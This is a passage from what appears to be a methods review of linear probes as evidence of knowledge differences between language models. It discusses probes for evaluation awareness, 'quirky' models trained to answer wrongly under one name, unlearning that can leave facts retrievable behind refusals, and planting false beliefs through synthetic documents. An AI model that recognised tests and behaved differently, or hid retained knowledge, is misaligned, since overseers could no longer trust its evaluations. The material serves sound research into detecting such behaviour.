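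All versions received the same tokens, without a chat template. A safety direction runs from the mean representation of safe prompts to that of unsafe prompts. Tsatsos measured rotation as the angle between the base model's safety direction and its successor's. The table gives these angles and the AUCs on prompt types excluded from the probes' training data.

| Base model and successor | Rotation | Base probe on base | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
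| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, instruct | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruct | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruct | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
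| Qwen2.5-32B, instruct | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Despite rotations of up to 35 degrees, the transferred probes' AUCs changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. But a small change can combine a gain from classes that are easier to separate with a loss from using the old direction. In the instruct version of Qwen2.5-14B, the refitted probe's AUC was 0.052 higher than the base model's, so the classes had become easier to separate. The transferred probe gained only 0.027 because it still used the old direction. A study that reports only the transferred score would underestimate how much the model had changed.

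By the cosine formula, a 30-degree rotation from perfect alignment still leaves 87% of the separation. In the sycophancy example, the probe was already 67 degrees off, so another 12 degrees halved the remaining separation.

On the distilled models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% this formula predicts. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. This result is tentative, because the estimates for single models are very uncertain and the instruction-tuned models showed no consistent pattern.

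Ying and colleagues have a better measure of whether two probes agree:

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂ / √( (w₁ᵀ Σ w₁)(w₂ᵀ Σ w₂) )

Here w₁ and w₂ are the probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data's hidden states. This measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same data, so disagreement in directions along which the hidden states barely vary has little effect on it. Across the pairs of datasets tested, it explained 98% of the variance in transferred AUC, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. These tests compared probes within one model, but the same reasoning explains why the angle between two models' directions can be large even when a probe still transfers.

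Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether the prompt starts with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as much as the safety direction, so the rotation is weak evidence of a change specific to safety. Reinforcement-learning versions of the base models were uninformative for this test because their hidden states had barely changed, so any probe would have transferred.

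The transferred probes' ranking held up better than their thresholds. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, the AUCs changed by −0.015 to +0.042 after distillation. But at the default threshold, the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming prompts on the distilled models, up from 29–42% on the base models. Someone who monitored only those false alarms could conclude that distillation had damaged the model's representation of harm, when much of the change was in the offset.

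A probe can also transfer successfully because every version of the model encodes the same cues in the text. The base probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest and by 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. For Llama-3.1-8B on OR-Bench, the probe scored 0.669 and the text classifier 0.640, so the probe's transfer to that model's successors is weak evidence that they preserve a concept of harm.

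### Base and instruct scores for evaluation awareness

Refitting a probe for each version avoids the rotation problem, but it can still give inconsistent results. Nayan and colleagues fitted probes for evaluation awareness at every layer of 11 base models and their instruction-tuned versions. They tested the probes on questions about whether the model is under its developer's oversight. The table gives the best AUC across layers.

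| Model | Base | Instruct | Change | Best layer, base to instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.675 | 0.687 | +0.013 | 16 to 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.755 | 0.707 | −0.048 | 4 to 4 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.761 | 0.680 | −0.081 | 16 to 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.773 | 0.755 | −0.017 | 32 to 13 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.696 | 0.810 | +0.114 | 46 to 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.595 | 0.718 | +0.123 | 12 to 12 |
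| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.770 | 0.860 | +0.090 | 14 to 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.757 | 0.696 | −0.061 | 2 to 12 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.753 | 0.707 | −0.047 | 23 to 9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.686 | 0.659 | −0.027 | 5 to 10 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.752 | 0.675 | −0.077 | 27 to 23 |

Four scores rose and seven fell, and the average change was almost zero. Many of the changes could be noise. On the full dataset of 400 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between two independent AUCs of about 0.72 is about ±0.07. Only five changes are larger than that, and three of them are increases. Using the same questions for both versions should narrow the interval, but choosing the best layer adds uncertainty.

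The best layer changed in nine of the 11 pairs. In Gemma-3-12B, it moved from layer 46 of 47 to layer 16. A comparison at one fixed layer could therefore show a loss when the signal had only moved to another layer. But the best layer can also change by chance, as Noël found with Manek's data, so these shifts alone don't show that training moved the signal.

Averaged over layers, scores fell in nine pairs, including three of the four in which the best score had risen. The direction of the change also reversed in three of the five Gemma pairs when Nayan and colleagues used test prompts that separate format from purpose. For example, Gemma-3-1B's loss of 0.081 became a gain of 0.048.

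Instruction tuning improved Gemma-2-9B's own judgements of whether chats were tests or ordinary use. Its AUC rose by 0.17, the largest gain in the study, although its best probe score on the oversight questions fell by 0.048. The two scores come from different tasks, so they don't show that the model gained an ability while losing the representation behind it. But the probe scores are clearly not a general measure of how instruction tuning affects evaluation awareness.

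### The same facts in different places

Researchers rarely know exactly which facts an ordinary language model has memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six facts, such as birth date, university and employer. They chose nearly all of these facts at random, so the facts could not be guessed from a person's name.

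Allen-Zhu and Li trained one model on a single biography of each person, always with the facts in the same order, and another on five biographies of each person, with different wording and shuffled sentences. Both models memorised the text almost perfectly. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict each fact from the last layer's hidden states at several points in the biography. The classifiers were nearly linear, with a small trainable adjustment to the word vectors.

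| Test | One biography per person | Five varied biographies per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer predicted before any fact has appeared | About 2% | 99.9% |
| Employer predicted just before it appears | Nearly 100% | 100% |
| Correct answers to questions after fine-tuning | 9.7% | 96.6% |

A probe placed just after the name would suggest that the first model had learned almost nobody's employer. But the model could output the employer once the preceding facts were in its input. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it had linked the employer to that sequence of facts instead of to the person's name.

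This difference affected how well the models answered questions. Both models received further training on questions and answers about half of the people, and the table's last row gives their accuracy on the other half. The first model could not answer most questions, even though it had memorised the biographies that contained the answers. It did best on birth dates (33% correct), because these always came directly after the name. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings didn't solve the problem.

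Adding more varied text about some people improved the model's answers about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the original training data, then fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on people with only one biography each rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed.

The first two models memorised the same facts, but only one could reliably retrieve them from a name. Whether they differ in knowledge depends on whether knowing a fact means storing it or being able to retrieve it. A probe at the name detects the difference in retrieval, which matters if people will ask the model questions, but it can't show that one model failed to store the facts.

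### What remains after unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove particular knowledge, such as personal data or dangerous biology, without training a new model from scratch. It is hard to verify because a model can pass obvious tests of unlearning and still have the knowledge. The model trained on one biography per person answered few questions correctly, and a probe at the name could barely predict the employer, yet the model could complete the original text. An evaluation should therefore include prompts that resemble the text the model learned the facts from, and probes at several tokens and layers.

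A drop in the score of a probe trained before unlearning is not enough to show that the model has lost the information, since a probe refitted after unlearning might still recover it. Refusals need a separate check because a model may have learned to decline questions about a topic while keeping the facts.

A refitted probe could score high because of surface cues, even if the knowledge is gone. The most direct control is a model with the same architecture and training, except that its data never included the facts. Suppose a refitted probe has an AUC of 0.90 before unlearning, 0.72 after it and 0.70 in the control model. Unlearning seems to leave 55% of the original signal if the baseline is chance, an AUC of 0.50 (0.22 out of 0.40), but only 10% if the baseline is the control model (0.02 out of 0.20).

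Training such a control takes a lot of compute for a large model. A classifier that reads only the text takes less, but it is a weaker substitute. It can detect differences in wording but not how much a model could infer from related facts that the unlearning left in place. The control is much easier with synthetic biographies, because a researcher could make a model unlearn some of the people, then compare its probe scores for them with its scores for invented people who were never in the training data. The facts used to test the probe must also be absent from the probe's training labels.

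## Which controls would make a gap evidence of a knowledge difference?

A gap between two models' probe scores is evidence of a knowledge difference if it remains after controlling for every other explanation. For each alternative explanation, the table lists a control and the result that would support a knowledge difference, assuming model A has the higher score.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that would count |
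| --- | --- | --- |
| The models read or wrote different text | Give both the same text and probe the same tokens | A still leads |
| Grading each model's own answers gave the probes different tasks | Use shared questions, with equal numbers of wrong answers from each model | A leads on both models' wrong answers |
| The framing suits A | Test both models under about ten framings | A leads under nearly all of them |
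| The probe memorised labels, or the search over layers favoured A | Repeat the whole procedure with random labels | A's lead is much larger than the difference between the null scores |
| A encodes a surface cue more clearly | Retest on examples where a text-only classifier is at chance | A still leads |
| The models have different threshold offsets | Compute AUCs within groups of prompts and fit a threshold for each model | A leads on both AUC and accuracy |
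| Training rotated or moved the information in B | Refit the probe at several layers and tokens | B doesn't catch up |
| Chance | Bootstrap the paired difference, refitting the probes each time | The interval excludes zero |
| The procedure invents gaps or misses real ones | Run it on models whose knowledge the researcher has fixed | It finds the planted gaps and no others |
| A holds the information but doesn't use it | Remove the probe's direction, then random directions for comparison | A's answers get worse only without the probe's direction |

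### One comparison, two endings

The numbers in this example are invented. Models A and B are chat models trained from the same base model. A study trained a probe on A, applied it unchanged to B, and reported AUCs of 0.88 for A and 0.79 for B on the same 1,000 facts. Each model had restated the facts in its own words, and the study used one framing and each model's best layer.

As a first control, the researcher tests both models on the same true and false statement of each fact, with the same checked labels. The scores become 0.87 and 0.79, a gap of 0.08. The researcher then repeats the test under 12 framings, because a single framing can reverse a ranking. Model A leads under 11 of them, and the average scores are 0.85 and 0.78.

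With random labels and the same search over layers, the null scores are 0.53 for A and 0.52 for B. Subtracting each null's excess over 0.5 from the model's original score leaves 0.82 for A and 0.76 for B. This correction is rough, because a search over layers inflates a score less when one layer is clearly the best. The result also depends on the choice of null. In seven real models, Noël found that the probe scored below a random-direction null in six but below a shuffled-label null in only three.

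A classifier given only the words reaches an AUC of 0.62. The researcher removes the facts whose wording best predicts the label until this classifier scores 0.50, which leaves 700 facts and corrected scores of 0.79 and 0.74. A stricter version of this control keeps the layout while replacing some of the content. In their logic test, Villuri and colleagues replaced each problem's premises with those of another problem, and the probe still scored 0.828, compared with 0.962 for the correct premises. For facts, the researcher could replace the names with invented ones and measure how much of the score remains.

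Up to this point, the gap could still lead to either ending.

| Step | Gap if it survives | Gap if it vanishes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Same texts and labels | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Average over 12 framings | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Null scores subtracted | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Text cues removed | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Margin AUC, as a separate check | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Probe refitted for B | 0.04 | 0.01 |
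| 95% interval from the paired bootstrap | 0.01 to 0.07 | −0.02 to 0.04 |

In the first ending, refitting raises B's score only from 0.74 to 0.75. A also leads when the researcher trains a probe on B and applies it to both models, with scores of 0.78 and 0.75. The models' own margins, which don't depend on a trained probe, have AUCs of 0.77 for A and 0.73 for B. Less than half of the original gap remains, but knowledge is now a good explanation for it.

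In the second ending, refitting raises B's score to 0.78, and B's probe scores B 0.04 higher than A, so each probe gives the higher score to the model it was fitted on. Most of the remaining gap arose because A's probe had the wrong direction for B. The margins are both 0.75, which also indicates that the models rank the statements equally well.

The drop at each step depends on the order of the steps, because the confounds overlap. The table therefore doesn't show that framing caused 0.01 of the gap. The most important figure is the gap that remains with all the controls in place.

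### Models with planted knowledge

A procedure strict enough to remove every false gap might also miss real ones. Positive controls test for this by using models for which the researcher already knows whether there is a real gap.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In Bob's arithmetic, for example, the result of an addition is the true sum with its first digit raised by one. They trained eight models on each of 12 datasets, for a total of 96 "quirky" models.

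The model uses the same weights under Alice's and Bob's prompts, so its stored knowledge is the same and only its answers differ. The pair is therefore a useful check for false alarms. On hard questions, probes trained on true labels had an AUC of 0.867 under Alice's prompts and 0.862 under Bob's, so refitting correctly showed almost no difference.

Transfer did less well. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones, and the best method scored 0.79. They compared this with a floor of 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and a ceiling of 0.87, from a probe trained on Alice's correct ones:

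share recovered = ( AUC − floor ) / ( ceiling − floor )

The best method recovered 75% of the gap on hard questions, and 89% when the training and test questions had the same mix of difficulty. This is a strong result for detecting truth behind false answers. But if 0.79 and 0.87 were read as the scores of two separate models, a reader would conclude that one knew less, when the shortfall here comes from the change of name, difficulty and layer.

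In later layers, a probe trained on Alice's prompts sometimes matched Bob's answers instead of the truth. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where the probe reached 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance, measured on the training context.

Wording also mattered, but its effect depended on the probe. When Mallen and colleagues replaced their single template with a mixture of ten or more, the average share recovered in Mistral 7B fell from 63% to 41%, even though ordinary logistic regression improved from 63% to 70%. The drop came mainly from methods that learn without truth labels. One of these, which searches for a direction that classifies a statement and its negation oppositely, fell from 67% to about zero. A positive control run with one type of probe or one template therefore doesn't validate another.

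Planting a behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the model learns it. On questions about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, so training had barely produced the intended mistakes. Dividing by that small difference gave meaningless recovery figures, some far below zero. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) measured how much changing the name altered each model's answers. Detectors of Bob's behaviour mostly failed on the Llama models in which the name had little effect. But on a sentiment task they did poorly even though the name had a strong effect, so weak training doesn't explain every failure.

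Quirky models vary a model's outputs while keeping its knowledge the same. A researcher could test whether a procedure detects missing knowledge by training two copies of a model on different but overlapping sets of invented biographies, as in the synthetic experiments described earlier. The procedure should find a gap on the biographies that only one copy was trained on and no gap on the shared ones.

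Experiments that plant facts in a model need a control for the text used to plant them. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false facts by training models on synthetic documents, then used truth probes to test whether the models represented them as true. A probe could pick out these facts because they came from synthetic text, so the study also planted true facts in the same way. When the probe's training data did not include the planted true facts, the probe picked out some of the false ones more easily. One probe also responded to how normal a statement seemed, which the study links to the many expressions of surprise in the synthetic documents.

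### What removing or steering a direction proves

Even a gap that survives all this may concern information that neither model uses in its answers. To test for use, researchers change the hidden states along the probe's direction and see what happens to the output. Mallen and colleagues reflected each hidden state h across a plane through the average state μ:

h′ = h − 2 ( (h − μ) · w ) w

Here w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. Reflecting a state that is three units above the average along w moves it to three units below and changes nothing else about it. Reflecting along the difference between class means affected the models' answers far more than reflecting along a logistic-regression direction. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where the difference-in-means probes had transferred best. In early layers, reflecting along any of the probes' directions made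 the answers close to random, probably because it produced states unlike those the models normally compute.

Such damage is the reason to include random directions. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to steer Qwen3-14B from one type of reasoning to another on at most 15 problems that it had got wrong. Steering with the intended direction corrected 40.0% of them, while random directions of the same size corrected 31.7% on average. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the intended one, so the p-value was (5 + 1)/(20 + 1) = 0.286. The smallest possible p-value with 20 random directions was 1/21, or 0.048. With so few problems, the result isn't good evidence that the intended direction has no effect either.

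It also matters which output the researcher measures. Adding a truth direction may raise every margin by about the same amount. This would change many answers, just as moving the decision threshold would, but leave the AUC of the margin the same. If removing the direction lowers that AUC and removing random directions doesn't, the model's ranking of true above false statements depends on the direction.

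Successful steering shows that a direction can influence the output. Successful removal, with random directions as a control, shows that the unmodified model relied on information along that direction, which is closer to what the researcher wants to establish. Neither shows that A knows more than B. Comparing effect sizes is risky because a smaller effect in B could mean that B has a second copy of the information elsewhere. It would be more useful to find that removing the direction from both models closes the gap between their margins.

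### When the probe and the model's words disagree

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared probe scores with signs of test awareness in the responses of six models (7 to 49 billion parameters). The probe separated prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from real conversations with an AUC above 0.70 at each model's best layer. The researchers collected three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 score each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing the answer because of a test). At every layer of every model, the absolute rank correlation between the probe and GPT-5.4 scores was below 0.19.

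The AUC measures how well the probe separates tests from ordinary conversations, while the correlation uses only tests. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly and still be unable to predict which test prompts will make a model mention testing. The two figures therefore don't establish that the models recognise tests without mentioning them.

The correlation also had little room to be high, because at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. Suppose that a share p of responses score 1 and the rest score 0. The rank correlation is then

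ρ = ( 2 × AUC − 1 ) × √( 3p(1 − p) ),

where the AUC measures how well the probe ranks the responses that mention testing above the others. Even a perfect ranking would give a correlation of only 0.41 for Olmo3-32B, where p was 6.1%, and 0.07 for Nemotron3-49B, where it was 0.17%. The highest observed correlation, 0.188 for Qwen3-32B, corresponds to an AUC of about 0.74 if each response counts as one observation. A correlation below 0.19 can therefore hide a fairly good ranking.

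This doesn't show that the probe works, because the best of several random directions reached a correlation of 0.134 in the same model, or an AUC of about 0.67. In four of the six models, the probe's highest correlation was below that of the best random direction. The study also tried a second scoring prompt, with a scale from 0 to 100, which gave positive scores to 57% to 67% of responses from the post-trained Olmo3 models. This left much more room for high correlations, but they stayed at about the level of random directions. However, most of the positive scores went to responses in which the model discussed its assigned role or instructions, not a test, so the second prompt was a poor measure of awareness.

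Steering the hidden states towards the "evaluation" side raised the average score by between 0.2 and 1.5 points in three of the four models tested, with irregular results in the fourth. The researchers built the direction from prompts that mention an AI evaluator, so adding it may just make a model more likely to write about evaluation. The higher scores therefore don't show that the unsteered model had noticed the test but didn't mention it in its answer.

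Researchers comparing models should compute both scores on the same examples. To find out whether model A recognises tests better than model B but mentions them less, they would need both models' statements about real conversations as well as about tests.

### Controls that remove the answer

A control can also remove the difference a study is looking for, as in the main result of Sahoo and colleagues. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 problems for each of three types of reasoning: deduction (applying rules), induction (generalising from examples) and abduction (finding the best explanation). A probe at layer 32 identified the type with 100% accuracy. The researchers then used regression to remove whatever they could predict about the hidden states from the source dataset, number of answer options and response length. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is about chance for three classes, and they concluded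 that the separation came entirely from format.

But every deductive problem came from LogiQA 2.0, every inductive one from ARC-Challenge and every abductive one from αNLI, so the source and the label carry the same information. Suppose that one coordinate of the hidden state represents the type of reasoning, with averages of 2 for deduction, 0 for induction and −2 for abduction. Removing the source subtracts each dataset's average, so all three averages become 0. When the class averages are equal, the best-fitting logistic regression gives the hidden state no weight. Apart from a small remainder left by the regression's penalty, the fall to chance was therefore guaranteed whether or not the model represents types of reasoning.

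Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may remove genuine signal and suggest removing only the number of options and the length. They are right that 100% accuracy is not evidence that the model represents reasoning type, because a probe that distinguished the datasets would score just as high, but the fall to chance does not strengthen that argument.

Another of their checks looks wrong. They report that the number of options alone predicts the type with 33.3% accuracy. But only the abductive problems had two options, so a classifier could get all of those right, guess between the other two types, and reach 66.7% accuracy.

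They also compared the model's written reasoning with a description of each type. The closest description was the intended one in 42.5% of cases, which is clearly above the 33.3% expected by chance, given several hundred responses. They nevertheless take this result as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way throughout. The above-chance match could come from differences between the datasets, so it doesn't settle whether the model's reasoning differs.

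The researchers could use datasets that each contain several types of reasoning, or train the probe on some datasets and test it on others. Adding more datasets would not fix the regression if each still contained only one type, because the dataset would still determine the label.

Comparisons of knowledge can fail in the same way. If a researcher keeps only questions that A and B answer equally well, and A does know more, this selection removes much of the difference. Before using control variables, the researcher can check how well they predict the label on their own. If they predict it perfectly, the corrected probe can't succeed. If they predict it partly, the researcher can run the same correction on models with planted knowledge to measure how much of a real gap it leaves.

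A sensible control can also fail to show a benefit. Noël predicted in writing, before testing on new framings, that leaving out the first and last layers would make comparisons between models more reliable. The 95% interval for the change in reliability ran from −0.283 to +0.244.

### When there is no gap

In the second ending of the invented comparison, the interval ran from −0.02 to 0.04. This doesn't show a difference, or that the models are equal, because A could still lead by 0.04. To claim equality, the researcher would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, such as 0.02 in either direction, and then get an interval entirely within those limits.

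A narrow interval around zero would still apply only to this probe and these facts. Both models might score 0.99 because the facts are too easy, or B might know more about subjects that the test leaves out. One model might also hold information in a form the probe can't detect. Suppose two coordinates are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for true statements and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for false ones. Their product separates the classes perfectly, but a linear probe has an AUC of 0.5 in every direction. If B stores extra facts in this form, a linear probe won't detect them.

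A small neural network could detect the product. According to Millière, a more complex probe gives a better estimate of all the information in the hidden states but is also more likely to pick up signals that the model doesn't use. Researchers who find no gap with a linear probe can therefore try a more complex one, with random labels as a control. They would still need behavioural evidence before treating any new gap as a difference in knowledge.

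Calibrated forced choice is a good first behavioural test. Each model must answer YES or NO to the same statements, and the researcher fits each model's threshold on other facts in the same format. In the first ending of the invented comparison, where the margins' AUCs were 0.77 and 0.73, the normal-distribution model used earlier predicts accuracies of about 70% and 67%. Accuracies near these would confirm that A can use its advantage to answer questions. The test can be nearly as sensitive as a probe, since the margins of the larger Qwen3 models ranked logical conclusions almost as well as the probes did.

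Forced choice tests whether a model recognises a fact, but a model might need help, such as light fine-tuning, to produce it. The researcher trains both models on the same few hundred questions and answers about other facts, so that they learn the format, and then tests them on the original facts. The test should include some invented facts that neither model can know, to check that the training hasn't taught them to guess from the wording. If B catches up with A, the original gap came mostly from how B expressed what it had stored. If A keeps its lead across several training lengths and learning rates, A probably has more knowledge that it can retrieve.

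A fine-tuned model needs a new probe for its hidden states, and the fine-tuning method can affect that probe's score. In the quirky models, the difference-in-means probe recovered 68% of the gap when fine-tuning adjusted a small set of added weights, and 57% when it adjusted all the weights.

Failure after fine-tuning is weaker evidence than success. Like the model trained on one biography per person, B may fail questions about text it has memorised. If B can complete passages like those in its training data but can't answer the questions, the two models differ in what they can retrieve, and B may have stored as many facts as A.
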